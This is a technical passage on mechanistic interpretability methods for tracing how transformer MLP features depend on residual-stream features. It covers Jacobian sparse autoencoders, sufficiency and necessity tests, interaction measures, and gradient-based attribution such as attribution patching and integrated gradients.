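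A fit can even find the wrong features. Suppose a is active on the word "bank" and b is active in text about finance, and each is sometimes active without the other. Suppose also that an earlier layer has produced a third residual feature, d, which is 1 exactly when both are active and has no weight into the neuron. Then 0.5d predicts the MLP's AND feature perfectly on the data, and a fit with a sparsity penalty will use d rather than any combination of a and b. But removing d would leave the AND feature unchanged, while removing a or b would switch it off.

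The post acknowledges that its connections are correlational, and a result in its appendix shows why good prediction may not reveal how a feature is computed. The same regression predicted many features of the attention layer's output from residual features at the same token position, although attention can also use information from every earlier position. The post estimates that attention can use about 20 active features at each of 200 positions, while the regression had only the 20 at the current position. Some of those attention features may depend only on the current token, but others may depend on earlier tokens and still be predictable from the current one, as much text is.

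So a fitted matrix is a useful summary of which features go together in a particular dataset. It is global because one matrix covers the whole dataset, but it has no advantage over other data-driven methods for a trigger that the data doesn't contain. To find out what the MLP itself does, one has to run it with changed inputs or take its derivatives.

### Dictionaries trained to have sparse connections

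Farnik and colleagues use derivatives. They start from the problem that ordinary SAEs make activations sparse but do nothing to make the connections between two dictionaries sparse. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a post announcing the work, compares the result to a Python function with tens of thousands of arguments, which would be hard to understand even if every argument had a clear name.

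Their method trains two dictionaries together, on the MLP's input x and on its output y, by minimizing

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ji|

MSE is the mean squared error of each reconstruction, J is the Jacobian between the two sets of features, and k is the number of features each dictionary keeps per token. The last term penalizes the sizes of the entries of J, so training favours pairs of dictionaries in which each MLP feature responds to few residual features. Setting λ = 0 gives two ordinary SAEs. The loss has no separate penalty on activations because keeping only the k largest already makes them sparse.

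The Jacobian must be fast to compute because it is recalculated at every training step. Farnik and colleagues include the step that keeps the k largest residual features in the function they differentiate. The slope with respect to every discarded feature is then exactly zero, which leaves a k × k block of slopes per token. Automatic differentiation would need k backward passes to compute that block, but for a standard MLP an explicit formula needs only three matrix multiplications and a few elementwise operations. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

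They trained pairs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using 300 million tokens for each pair. They measured sparsity by the share of slopes above small thresholds such as 0.01, because slopes between active features are almost never exactly zero. The penalty made that share much smaller than in ordinary SAEs. At λ = 0.5 for the largest model, or 1 for the smallest, putting the reconstructions into the model harmed its predictions only slightly more than using those from ordinary SAEs. Reconstruction got clearly worse for λ above 1, almost entirely in the output dictionary. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can use a description of a feature to predict where it activates, stayed about the same.

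A penalty on slope size could lower the count of slopes above a threshold just by shrinking every slope. Farnik and colleagues checked for this using norms that give increasing weight to the largest slopes, since uniform shrinkage would lower all of these norms by the same proportion. The slopes shrank slightly overall, but most of the change came from concentration in fewer pairs.

They also trained dictionaries on copies of the models with random weights. The Jacobians of trained models were sparser in every comparison, and the penalty made a much larger difference in trained models than in the random copies. Ordinary SAEs showed only a small advantage for trained models. This suggests that the penalty picks up structure the model learned.

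A commenter on the announcement objected that the same count would fall if training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant. The check on norms doesn't settle this, because it concerns the effect of the penalty, not the difference between trained and random models. The reply was that more statistics on this comparison would indeed be useful, but that the comparison wasn't a central claim of the paper. The commenter also pointed out that stretching the activations along one output feature's direction increases all the slopes into that feature. This is a problem for any table of connections because its entries depend on the scale of each feature. A slope of 0.1 may matter a lot for one MLP feature and hardly at all for another.

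### How straight the responses are

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested large ones. They picked a residual feature and an MLP feature that were both active on some token, varied the residual feature's coefficient while holding the others fixed, and ran the real MLP each time. The coefficient ranged from 0 to at least 5, and its median value on real text was 2.5. Because they recomputed the output after each change, a feature like d in the "bank" example would have shown no effect.

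Of 10,000 such response curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is zero up to a threshold and then jumps to a sloping line. The remaining 2% fit neither shape, but most of them were close to straight.

The jumps may come more from the dictionary than from the MLP. The output dictionary keeps only its 32 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. An MLP feature whose activation falls smoothly will therefore drop suddenly to zero when it falls out of the top 32, even if the MLP's response has no kink.

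In a second test, they subtracted 1 from the residual feature's coefficient and compared the resulting change in the MLP feature with the slope. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs in layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter model, the slope predicted the size of the change almost exactly. In layer 3 of the smallest model, which they examined more closely, the figure was 97.5%. Most of the exceptions there, 2.1% of all pairs, had a slope near zero but a large change, because subtracting 1 moved the coefficient below a jump and switched the MLP feature off.

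Those exceptions may be the most important cases for understanding what computes an MLP feature, because in them the residual feature keeps the MLP feature on. They are only 2.1% of active pairs, but with 1,024 active pairs per token, that is still about 21 per token.

The high percentages also count every pair equally, including pairs with almost no connection. In layer 15 of the largest model, the median pair had an average absolute slope of 0.0007, so subtracting 1 from the residual feature changes the MLP feature by less than a thousandth. Such a nearly flat response is easy to predict. Weighting each pair by the size of its effect would make the percentage more informative. One of the strongest connections, with slopes of about 0.4, joined two features that both activate just before the end of a negative contraction, on the "didn" of "didn't" or the "couldn" of "couldn't". Here the MLP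 seems mostly to pass on something the stream already contained, so even a strong and nearly linear connection may explain little about how the model first computed it.

The results also apply to a narrower situation than the word "linear" suggests. Training with the Jacobian penalty noticeably raised the share of straight responses, so the figure for ordinary SAEs is lower than 88%. The test required both features to be active at the start, so it does not show which inactive residual features could switch on an inactive MLP feature. The function starts from the MLP's direct input, which leaves out the division in normalization. All of these models also have ungated MLPs. Farnik and colleagues expect the Jacobian calculation to extend fairly easily to gated ones, but the responses there may not be as straight, because in a gated neuron one residual feature can set the slope of the response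 to another.

How far the slopes agree from one input to the next is a separate measurement.

### Interactions across GELU

Even on a single input, a neuron's output can change linearly with each feature varied alone without the features' effects adding. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a pre-activation of 1, and two residual features each contribute 0.8 to it. Gradually removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0.2 in a straight line. If the effects added, removing both would give −0.6, but the actual output is 0. Varying one feature at a time would not reveal this difference.

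*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* measures this kind of interaction in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The method approximates the MLP's input matrix by a product of two sparse matrices, which gives 1,536 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the normalized stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that sum, to the neurons' pre-activations. On each token, the interaction of two units is the departure from additivity defined earlier, which is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6 for the ReLU neuron above. Multiplying this by the MLP's output matrix gives the interaction's effect on the residual stream. The paper combines the sizes of these effects over 8,192 tokens and divides the result by the geometric mean of the two units' individual effects to get a ratio R. R is 0 when the units' effects always add, and 0.1 when the interaction is a tenth as large as their typical individual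 effect.

The 128 units with the largest downstream effects form 8,128 pairs. Across these pairs, the mean R was 0.093 and the median 0.089. About a quarter of the pairs, 2,130, reached 0.10, but only 113 reached 0.15 and four reached 0.20. The highest value was 0.221, for a pair whose interaction had a typical size of 2.1, compared with 11.1 and 8.1 for the two units' own effects. Four units recur among the strongest pairs, so some of the nonlinearity is concentrated in a few places, but there is a moderate amount almost everywhere.

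Adding the two effects is a decent approximation for any single pair, but interactions accumulate. Each of the 128 units has 127 partners. If a unit's interactions with them point in unrelated directions and all have the average R, they combine to √127 × 0.093, or about 1.05, which is as large as the unit's own effect. This rough estimate ignores interactions among three or more units, and real interactions could partly cancel or reinforce one another. Still, a mean of 0.093 is not enough to conclude that a unit has similar effects on two very different backgrounds.

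Residual features from an SAE could behave better or worse than these units. The units are pieces of a weight matrix and almost always have some nonzero value, while a sparse dictionary might have 32 features active on a token. If a feature has 31 active partners and the average R is the same, the estimate falls to about 0.52. The feature's effect could then still change by about half its size when a test switches it on alone, without the other active features.

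## Testing which residual features are enough to switch on an MLP feature

Running the real MLP on chosen inputs avoids the main error of the naive product, because it includes φ. To test whether a residual feature is enough to activate an MLP feature, we switch on the residual feature and check whether the MLP feature becomes active. The result depends heavily on how strong the residual feature is and what else is in the stream.

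### The procedure

1. Choose a background x₀, a value of the residual stream just before the MLP for which the MLP feature is off.
2. Look up m_i, the largest coefficient that residual feature i reaches on a large sample of text.
3. Add the feature at that strength, x = x₀ + m_i f_i. If the background already contains the feature with coefficient c, add only (m_i − c) f_i.
4. Apply the model's normalization to x and run the MLP.
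5. Encode the neuron activations, or the MLP's output, with the MLP dictionary.
6. List the MLP features that are active now and were off on the background.

One run tests residual feature i against every MLP feature, so 16,384 residual features need 16,384 runs of a single layer.

A test of whether a residual feature is enough to switch on an MLP feature has to use activation strengths that the residual feature reaches in data. With b at 0, the AND feature ReLU(a + b − 1.5) stays off when a is 1 but has an activation of 0.5 when a is 2, so a is sufficient on its own only if it exceeds 1.5 on real text.

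The largest observed value isn't always a good choice, though, because it may come from one of the outlier activations at the start of a text. A high percentile is safer. It also helps to try several strengths, since an MLP feature can switch on and then off again as its input grows. The earlier example, ReLU(a) − 3 ReLU(a − 5), peaks at 5 when a = 5 and falls to zero at a = 7.5. With the dictionary's final ReLU, the feature's output would be zero at a = 8, so a single test there would miss that it switches on at lower strengths.

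### Choosing the background

An empty stream is a bad background because of normalization. Suppose the stream has d dimensions and contains only c f_i, where f_i has unit length and c > 0. The root mean square of its entries is c/√d, and dividing by that gives √d f_i, whatever the value of c. Coefficients of 0.1 and 10 therefore produce almost the same MLP input, differing slightly because models add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Layer normalization has the same problem. In both cases, normalization discards the feature's scale taken from data, and the feature makes up the whole normalized vector, which hardly ever happens on real text.

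When the stream contains something besides f_i, the coefficient of f_i still matters after normalization. If this background has length 10 and is at right angles to f_i, a coefficient of 1 makes the feature's component about 0.10 of the stream's length, and a coefficient of 3 makes it about 0.29.

To test whether a residual feature is enough to switch on an MLP feature, one can add it to a few hundred real stream vectors on which the MLP feature is off, then report the share on which the MLP feature switches on. A share of 95% means the residual feature is close to sufficient by itself, while 5% means it probably also needs something that only those few backgrounds contain. Real stream vectors are a better background than the average over many tokens. Vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel in an average, so the average is shorter than a typical stream vector, and normalization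 then enlarges whatever one adds to it.

A claim of sufficiency means little without this information. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for sufficient circuits in simulations built from maps of animals' neural wiring, defines sufficiency relative to the intervention, the input distribution and the search budget, among other things. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a model component sufficient if swapping its activations between two nearly identical sentences shifts the predicted verb towards the one that fits the other sentence. In that test, the rest of the sentence is the background, and it may supply much of what the component needs to shift the prediction.

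### Causes that single additions don't reveal

Adding one feature at a time can't find a conjunction such as the AND feature if neither coefficient exceeds 1.

The test also can't detect inhibition, because an MLP feature that is already off can't go lower. For example, the residual feature for "said" after a quotation mark had a negative weight in the fitted map for layer 1, but it would appear to do nothing here. Finding inhibitors requires starting from backgrounds on which the MLP feature is active.

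Some residual features affect an MLP feature only by changing the effect of other residual features. In a gated neuron, for example, a residual feature may open the gate while w_in · x is zero, so the output stays at zero. Measuring the MLP feature's pre-activation instead of its activation reveals some of these partial effects, but it doesn't help with the AND feature, because the ReLU neuron outputs 0 whether its own pre-activation is −1.5 or −0.5.

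Testing every pair of residual features would find two-way conjunctions. With 16,384 residual features, there are about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. Testing all the pairs on one background is feasible for a small model. If W_in f_i is computed in advance, each test takes little more than one evaluation of φ per neuron, or about 275 billion evaluations in total for a layer of 2,048 neurons. Using 500 backgrounds multiplies that by 500. The results would also be hard to use, because if one pair in 10,000 switches on the target, someone has to interpret more than 13,000 pairs.

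Data on which features are active together can shorten the list of pairs to test. With 32 active features per token, each token contains 496 active pairs, so a million tokens contain 496 million pair occurrences. That averages almost four per possible pair, so one or two occurrences don't suggest that two features belong together. Requiring at least 100 occurrences leaves at most 4.96 million pairs, under 4% of the total.

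*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) prunes in a similar way, by counting which features appear in the same sentence and keeping each one's strongest neighbours. An MLP works on one token at a time, so the counts should be per token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) instead fits an Ising model, which gives each feature a tendency to be active and each pair a coupling. Two features that appear together only because both accompany a third get a weak coupling. The couplings are useful for deciding which pairs to test first, but two weakly coupled features can still both be in the MLP's input, so a weak coupling isn't a good reason to exclude a pair. Both kinds of pruning also discard rare triggers, and finding those was a reason to read the circuit from the weights.

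### Sufficient and necessary

A residual feature is necessary in some context if removing it switches the MLP feature off. A residual feature can be sufficient without being necessary if another one that is present would also switch the MLP feature on. For example, suppose an MLP feature computes ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), where the residual features a and b are each 0 or 1. The result is 1 if either or both are present, so the MLP feature computes OR. When both are present, removing just one leaves the MLP feature at 1, so neither is necessary, although each is sufficient alone.

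| Toy feature | Adding a when b = 0 | Removing a when b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 |
| OR: ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Sum: a + b | 0 → 1 | 2 → 1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same three cases for connections between larger components, such as attention heads and whole MLPs. Replacing normal activations one at a time with ones from an altered prompt finds every input of an AND but not every input of an OR. Restoring normal activations in a run on the altered prompt does the reverse. A greedy search that removes components as it goes keeps only one input of an OR, and the search order determines which one.

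They propose running both replacement and restoration and comparing the results. Connections that only replacement finds belong to ANDs, those that only restoration finds belong to ORs, and those that both find are additive. On a task in GPT-2 Small, removing two connections from an AND did about as much damage as removing one, while removing one from an OR did little. The OR result follows partly from the method, which assigns a connection to an OR when removing it alone seems not to matter. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If one list is much longer than the other, additive connections get labelled as AND or OR. Still, the comparison applies directly to residual features, where adding one to an inactive background and removing one from an active example give the two columns of the table.

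Another way to look for redundancy is to remove everything a search found and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things and finds no strong, compact backup, but cautions that the search could miss a backup spread over many connections. *ApproxBrain* notes that sufficient sets are generally not unique. Finding one set of residual features that activates an MLP feature therefore doesn't rule out others.

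Working with dictionary features doesn't remove these difficulties. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features were about as necessary as circuits of neurons on every task examined.

### Combinations that never occur

A positive result can be misleading if the test puts the model in a state that no text produces. In the pentagon example, activating features 1 and 3 together gave a false reading for feature 2. This might switch on an MLP feature that depends on the direction of feature 2, so the test would list features 1 and 3 as a sufficient pair even if they never occur together in text.

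*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) measured how much activations built from SAE latents differ from real ones. The researchers took a real activation from layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, moved it towards a target in 100 small steps, and recorded how far the final layer's activation moved. That activation typically changed little at first and then jumped.

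| Target | Average step at which the final layer changed fastest |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations | 52.5 |
| SAE features matched for how often they are active | 49.6 |
| SAE features also matched for the angles between them | 43.5 |

Both kinds of artificial combination kept the coefficients of a real activation, but the one that ignored angles behaved more like a random point than a real activation. It differed from the combination that matched angles partly because it was farther from the starting point. Matching the angles helped, but small changes near real activations still had less effect on the final layer. A test that adds a feature without regard to the others already present is closer to the method that ignored angles.

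*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This may be harmless, but it can activate hidden pathways that normal inputs never use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network we have no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason. A simple check on a candidate pair is to find real tokens where both residual features are active. If the MLP feature is off on most of them, the pair isn't sufficient in practice. If there are no such tokens, the intervention result shows only how the MLP behaves as a function, not how the model uses it.

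### Starting from real examples

Cunningham and colleagues searched for the closing-parenthesis circuit by removing features from 20 real contexts in which the target was already active, so they avoided most implausible states. Many features in the resulting tree have a similar meaning to a feature in another layer, and often a similar direction. Some of the links may therefore show the residual stream carrying a feature forward, without any new computation in the MLP.

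For an MLP feature, one can limit the search to the step from residual features to the MLP by removing residual features at the MLP's input and rerunning only the normalization and the MLP. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so only the active ones need testing. With 32 active features in each of 20 contexts, this takes 640 runs of one layer instead of more than 20,000 passes through the model.

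This search finds features that are necessary in the sampled contexts, so it can miss redundant causes. If a parenthesis contains both a date and an acronym, and either would keep the target active, removing one may barely lower the target's activation. Averaging over contexts also hides causes. A residual feature that is fully responsible for the target in two of the 20 contexts has an average effect of 10%, and ranks below one that contributes 20% in every context. Listing the effects separately for each context avoids this.

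A different twenty contexts might also give a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by rerunning a circuit search on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components on which the runs agree. For a required level of agreement τ and a probability p of deleting each example, a component's status stays the same, with high confidence, under any

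⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, that is five. But with only 20 contexts, p = 0.9 leaves an average of two per run, so the method needs a larger sample. On GPT-2 Small, the circuits it kept used up to 80% fewer connections at equal or better accuracy. The guarantee concerns stability, so a component can pass without being sufficient for anything.

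### Whether separately measured effects add up

Both kinds of test usually measure one feature at a time. Building a set from the features with the largest effects works only if those effects roughly add. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested whether they do, measuring effects on the model's final predictions.

For each prompt, they selected the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token. They kept some of these features, removed the rest, and left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a number such as the difference between the logits of two possible answers. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets per prompt, fitted an additive model and a pairwise model to 256 of them, and tested both on the other 128. The additive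 model has a constant and one coefficient per feature, and the pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs.

Their main measure is the share of the response's variance that the additive model fails to explain. Across 18 combinations of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, the median share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. The additive model also ranked the held-out subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978; adding pairwise terms raised this to 0.996. Its mistakes were more noticeable in predicting whether a subset gave a higher or lower response than the full set, which it got wrong for about 9% of subsets on average, compared with 5% for the pairwise model.

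These figures are encouraging, but they come from fairly late layers, where less computation remains to distort the response. At layer 8 of Llama, the unexplained share was 28% for recalling facts and 32% for comparing numbers. SAE features have an advantage over arbitrary directions. When Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions within the space they span, keeping their sum the same, the unexplained share rose in all 18 combinations, in one case from 2% to 12%.

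The additive model in this study is fitted to the joint subsets, so no other additive model can have a smaller error over all subsets. An additive model built from single-feature tests can have a much larger error. For example, the OR feature has values 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the four subsets of a and b. The best additive fit is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which leaves a third of the variance unexplained. Removing each feature from the full pair gives two effects of zero, so the resulting model predicts 1 for every subset. Adding each feature to the empty set gives two effects of 1, so that model predicts 2 for the pair. Both models have a squared error equal to 4/3 of the variance, which is worse than always predicting the average.

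A second experiment is closer to the sufficiency test because it adds feature directions instead of removing active ones. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for improving Llama's answers to multiple-choice questions, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy for 1,024 combinations. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, compared with 39% for the pairwise model, and the rank correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.78 with pairwise terms. However, pairwise terms made the predictions worse for law questions. The directions are spread over many layers and accuracy is a coarse measure, so the difference from the first experiment may not be due entirely to adding features.

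Neither experiment measures the activation of an MLP feature. A final logit combines many paths through the model, which may smooth out the thresholds of individual features, so a single MLP feature could be less additive than these results suggest. Ranking residual features by their separate effects is a reasonable way to propose a set, particularly when the features are already active, but one then has to test the whole set together. If the set fails to activate the target, a missing conjunction or an inhibitor is a likely reason.

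### Circuits with a proof of sufficiency

All these tests use a finite number of backgrounds, whereas a proof could cover every background in a stated range. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) showed how to use an understanding of a small model's mechanism to write a shorter proof of its performance. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove claims about the circuits themselves, using software that checks whether a network's output can leave given bounds.

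They join the full network to a copy of the circuit and use the software to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ. In one version, the input varies over a continuous neighbourhood while the components outside the circuit have fixed values. In the other, the input is fixed and the outside components take every value that some range of inputs could give them. The second version corresponds to testing a set of residual features on all permitted backgrounds.

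The experiments used small image classifiers. Circuits found by checking sampled inputs stayed within the tolerance over the whole neighbourhood in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the components outside the circuit varied, circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their average held in 33% to 63% of cases. Certified circuits hold in every case by construction and were about the same size, but they took much longer to find. For handwritten digits, certifying a circuit over an input neighbourhood took about ten minutes, compared with 0.3 seconds for sampling.

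Hadad and colleagues also show why removing components one at a time may not give the smallest sufficient set. In their example, six components combine by XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and the result always equals an input x₂. One component copies x₂, and two others copy a second input x₁. These three are sufficient because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a one-at-a-time search stops there, even though the copy of x₂ is sufficient by itself.

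They prove that this can't happen if adding components to a sufficient circuit never breaks it. Sets of residual features don't have this property when tested on a single background, because adding an inhibitor can switch the MLP feature off. The sets do have it if "sufficient" means that the MLP feature stays on for every permitted combination of the other features, because that requirement already covers the inhibitors. Under that definition, removing features one at a time leads to a set from which no group can be dropped, though a different, smaller sufficient set may still exist.

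With ReLU neurons and a fixed normalization factor, existing verifiers can in principle check this stricter condition exactly. Deciding which combinations to permit is hard. If every coefficient may range from 0 to its maximum, the permitted backgrounds include one with all 16,384 features at full strength, and few sets could keep an MLP feature on against every inhibitor at once. Allowing only 32 active features is more realistic, but a proof would still have to cover the 31 strongest inhibitors appearing together, which may never happen in text.

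## Tracing an MLP feature with activation times gradient

In the 2023 forum exchange, the respondent's last idea was to multiply each feature's activation by the gradient. The method takes one input on which the MLP feature is active and estimates how much each residual feature contributes there. With c_i for the coefficient of residual feature i and g_j for the activation of MLP feature j, the score is

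c_i × ∂g_j/∂c_i

The second factor is the slope J_ji from the Jacobian. One backward pass from g_j gives the gradient with respect to the residual stream, and the slope for feature i is the dot product of that gradient with f_i. A single pass is therefore enough to score every residual feature and the dictionary's error vector, which is also part of the stream.

A residual feature with a coefficient of 0 always scores 0, although its gradient may still be informative. If the MLP feature itself is off, one differentiates its pre-activation instead.

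### Three scores for the same toy features

We can check the score by ablation, which means setting c_i to zero, rerunning the MLP and measuring how far g_j drops. The drop equals the score exactly if g_j changes linearly as c_i goes from 0 to its original value, and differs from it otherwise.

Integrated gradients is a compromise between them. It starts from a baseline, here all coefficients at zero, and moves every coefficient in a straight line to its actual value. The score is c_i times the average slope along the way:

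c_i × ∫₀¹ ∂g_j/∂c_i (tc) dt

These scores always add up to the difference between g_j on the input and g_j at the baseline.

| Toy feature | Input | Activation | Activation times gradient | Ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | a = 1, b = 1 | 0.5 | 1 each | 0.5 each | 0.25 each |
| AND: ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
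| Clip: ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) | a = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |

For AND with both inputs at 1, the neuron is on and both slopes are 1. The gradient scores add up to 2, although the activation is only 0.5, because they leave out the bias of −1.5. Removing either input switches the neuron off, so each ablation score is the full 0.5 and their sum is twice the activation. On the path from zero, both inputs rise together and the neuron switches on three quarters of the way along. The slopes are 1 only for the last quarter, so each input scores 0.25.

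When b is 0, all the scores are 0. This is correct, since there is no activation to divide up, but the scores then don't show what would switch the feature on. As in the sufficiency tests, using the MLP feature's pre-activation instead doesn't help.

The clip feature is flat at a = 2, so its gradient score is 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the whole path, including the first half, where the feature is still rising. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1. For OR, when two inputs are each sufficient, the gradient and ablation both give them a score of 0, while integrated gradients divides the activation between them.

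Integrated gradients depends on the path and the baseline. If a moves while b stays at 1, the result for AND is 0.5, the same as ablation, because the average slope times the distance is the change in the output. If the baseline is a = 1 and b = 0, then b's score is the whole 0.5 and a's is 0. Two of these scores can disagree without either being wrong, because ablation measures the effect of removing one feature and leaving everything else in place, while integrated gradients divides up the total change from a chosen starting point.

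### Attribution patching

Most of the research on this kind of score has aimed at the model's output and not at an MLP feature. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a single activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. It needs a separate run for every activation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2022), replaced those runs with a linear estimate. If a feature's coefficient is c on the prompt under study and c′ on the other, the estimated change in an output m is

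(c′ − c) × ∂m/∂c

With c′ = 0, this is activation times gradient with the sign reversed. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the model. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for all the attention heads of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

The choice of the second prompt determines which features can get a nonzero score, because a feature with the same coefficient on both prompts gets 0. Suppose an MLP feature is active on "is" in "it is". Comparing "it is" with "it was" can show that the feature depends on "is", but not that it depends on "it".

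Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. A single residual feature is usually a small part of the stream, so the approximation should be more accurate for it. He presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which are then checked with activation patching. False negatives are therefore worse than false positives, because checking only the shortlisted features won't reveal one that the method missed.

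In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two common sources of false negatives. One occurs, as with the clip feature, when a function is flat at the current input but not at the other one. They saw this mostly in attention. The softmax turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1, and it barely responds to changes in the scores once one weight is close to 1. To fix this, they recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the model.

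The other source is cancellation. An early feature can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the indirect effect by 5% gives −0.9975, which shrinks the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of its true size. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Among the worst false negatives this method corrected in MLP nodes, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. Another had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

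They recommend actually patching the highest-scoring nodes. They then patch random subsets of the remaining nodes to get a statistical bound on the size of any effects the ranking missed.

When a single MLP separates a residual feature from an MLP feature, exact ablation is fast enough without the gradient, because it takes only one run of that layer per active feature. The gradient is useful when there are many tokens or many target features, or when the sources are several layers back.

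Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching on the edges between model components to find circuits, and reported better results than all automated methods that existed at the time. *RelP* (2025) describes the method as noisy and less reliable in deep, highly nonlinear networks. It keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the local gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing an output's value backwards through a network layer by layer.

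### Pulling an MLP feature back into the residual stream

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* followed an earlier attempt by the same researchers to use gradients. In a two-week project in early 2024, they traced five MLP features in GELU-1L and GELU-2L, language models with one and two layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They chose the features mostly by interest but reported every case they started, so the five aren't a selection of successes.

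They differentiated an MLP feature's pre-activation with respect to the residual stream on one strongly activating example, which gives a vector n in the stream. Near that example, n · x approximates the pre-activation up to a constant, so the dot product of n with any direction in the stream measures how strongly that direction connects to the feature. They ranked all 48,262 vocabulary tokens by the dot product of n with their embeddings, which measures how much each token would raise the feature through the direct path from the embedding. They also passed n back through the attention heads' weights to find the tokens that would raise the feature if a head attended to them.

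One feature in GELU-1L seemed to respond only to the token `('` in computer code. That token came first in the ranking, as expected, but the Hindi character ह was also near the top. When the researchers put ह into a prompt, the feature responded, though less strongly than to `('`. The dataset examples with the highest activations had not shown this. Similar embeddings don't explain it, because other tokens have embeddings closer to that of `('` and don't trigger the feature. People had hoped to find rare triggers like this one by reading weights.

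The same ranking for one of the attention heads put the token "Illustration" first, but that token had no effect in initial tests. The list therefore mixed a real trigger with what was probably an artefact of the linear approximation, and only running the model could distinguish them.

Results were also mixed for a feature that activates on "it is" after punctuation. For one attention head, all of the top 20 tokens looked unrelated, including the word fragments "stitial" and "undes". Placing these two fragments before "it is" raised the feature's activation to 1.52 and 1.63, compared with 1.39 for "then it is". A comma raised it further, to 1.73. The full stop also raises the activation but ranked only 9,097th. The top 20 therefore included real triggers for the feature but left out the punctuation that activates it in ordinary text.

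The method failed worst on a feature for the `'t` at the end of words like "doesn't". On one example, it estimated that attention to tokens other than the first contributed only 0.34 in total to the feature's activation. Replacing the attention output with one from a prompt where the feature was off changed the activation by 1.12, so attention mattered more than the gradient had suggested.

### How far the gradient carries

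The researchers then tested how well a gradient taken at one input describes the MLP at others. For the `'t` feature, they used the prompt "The quick brown fox" followed by various final tokens. They added the vector n to the stream before the MLP and recorded the feature's raw score (its value before the dictionary's bias and ReLU). They also measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's own gradient and the gradient for "doesn't", which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

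| Last token | Raw score | Raw score after adding n | Similarity, normalization frozen | Similarity, normalization differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Adding n raised the score on all five prompts, but it had about half the effect where the feature started out least active. The increase was 2.9 for "testing" and 6.1 for "dont". If the MLP were linear, the increase would be the same every time.

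They compared gradients across 48 examples for a feature in the second layer of GELU-2L that is active on the quotation mark opening a value in a Python dictionary. The examples were spread evenly over the range of raw scores. The average cosine similarity between two gradients was 0.70 among the 24 highest-scoring examples, 0.31 among the 24 lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. The similarity jumped at about the point where the feature starts to activate. The feature dictionary's ReLU can't be the cause, since they left it out of the derivative. They suggest that strongly activating inputs lie in a cluster where the MLP behaves similarly.
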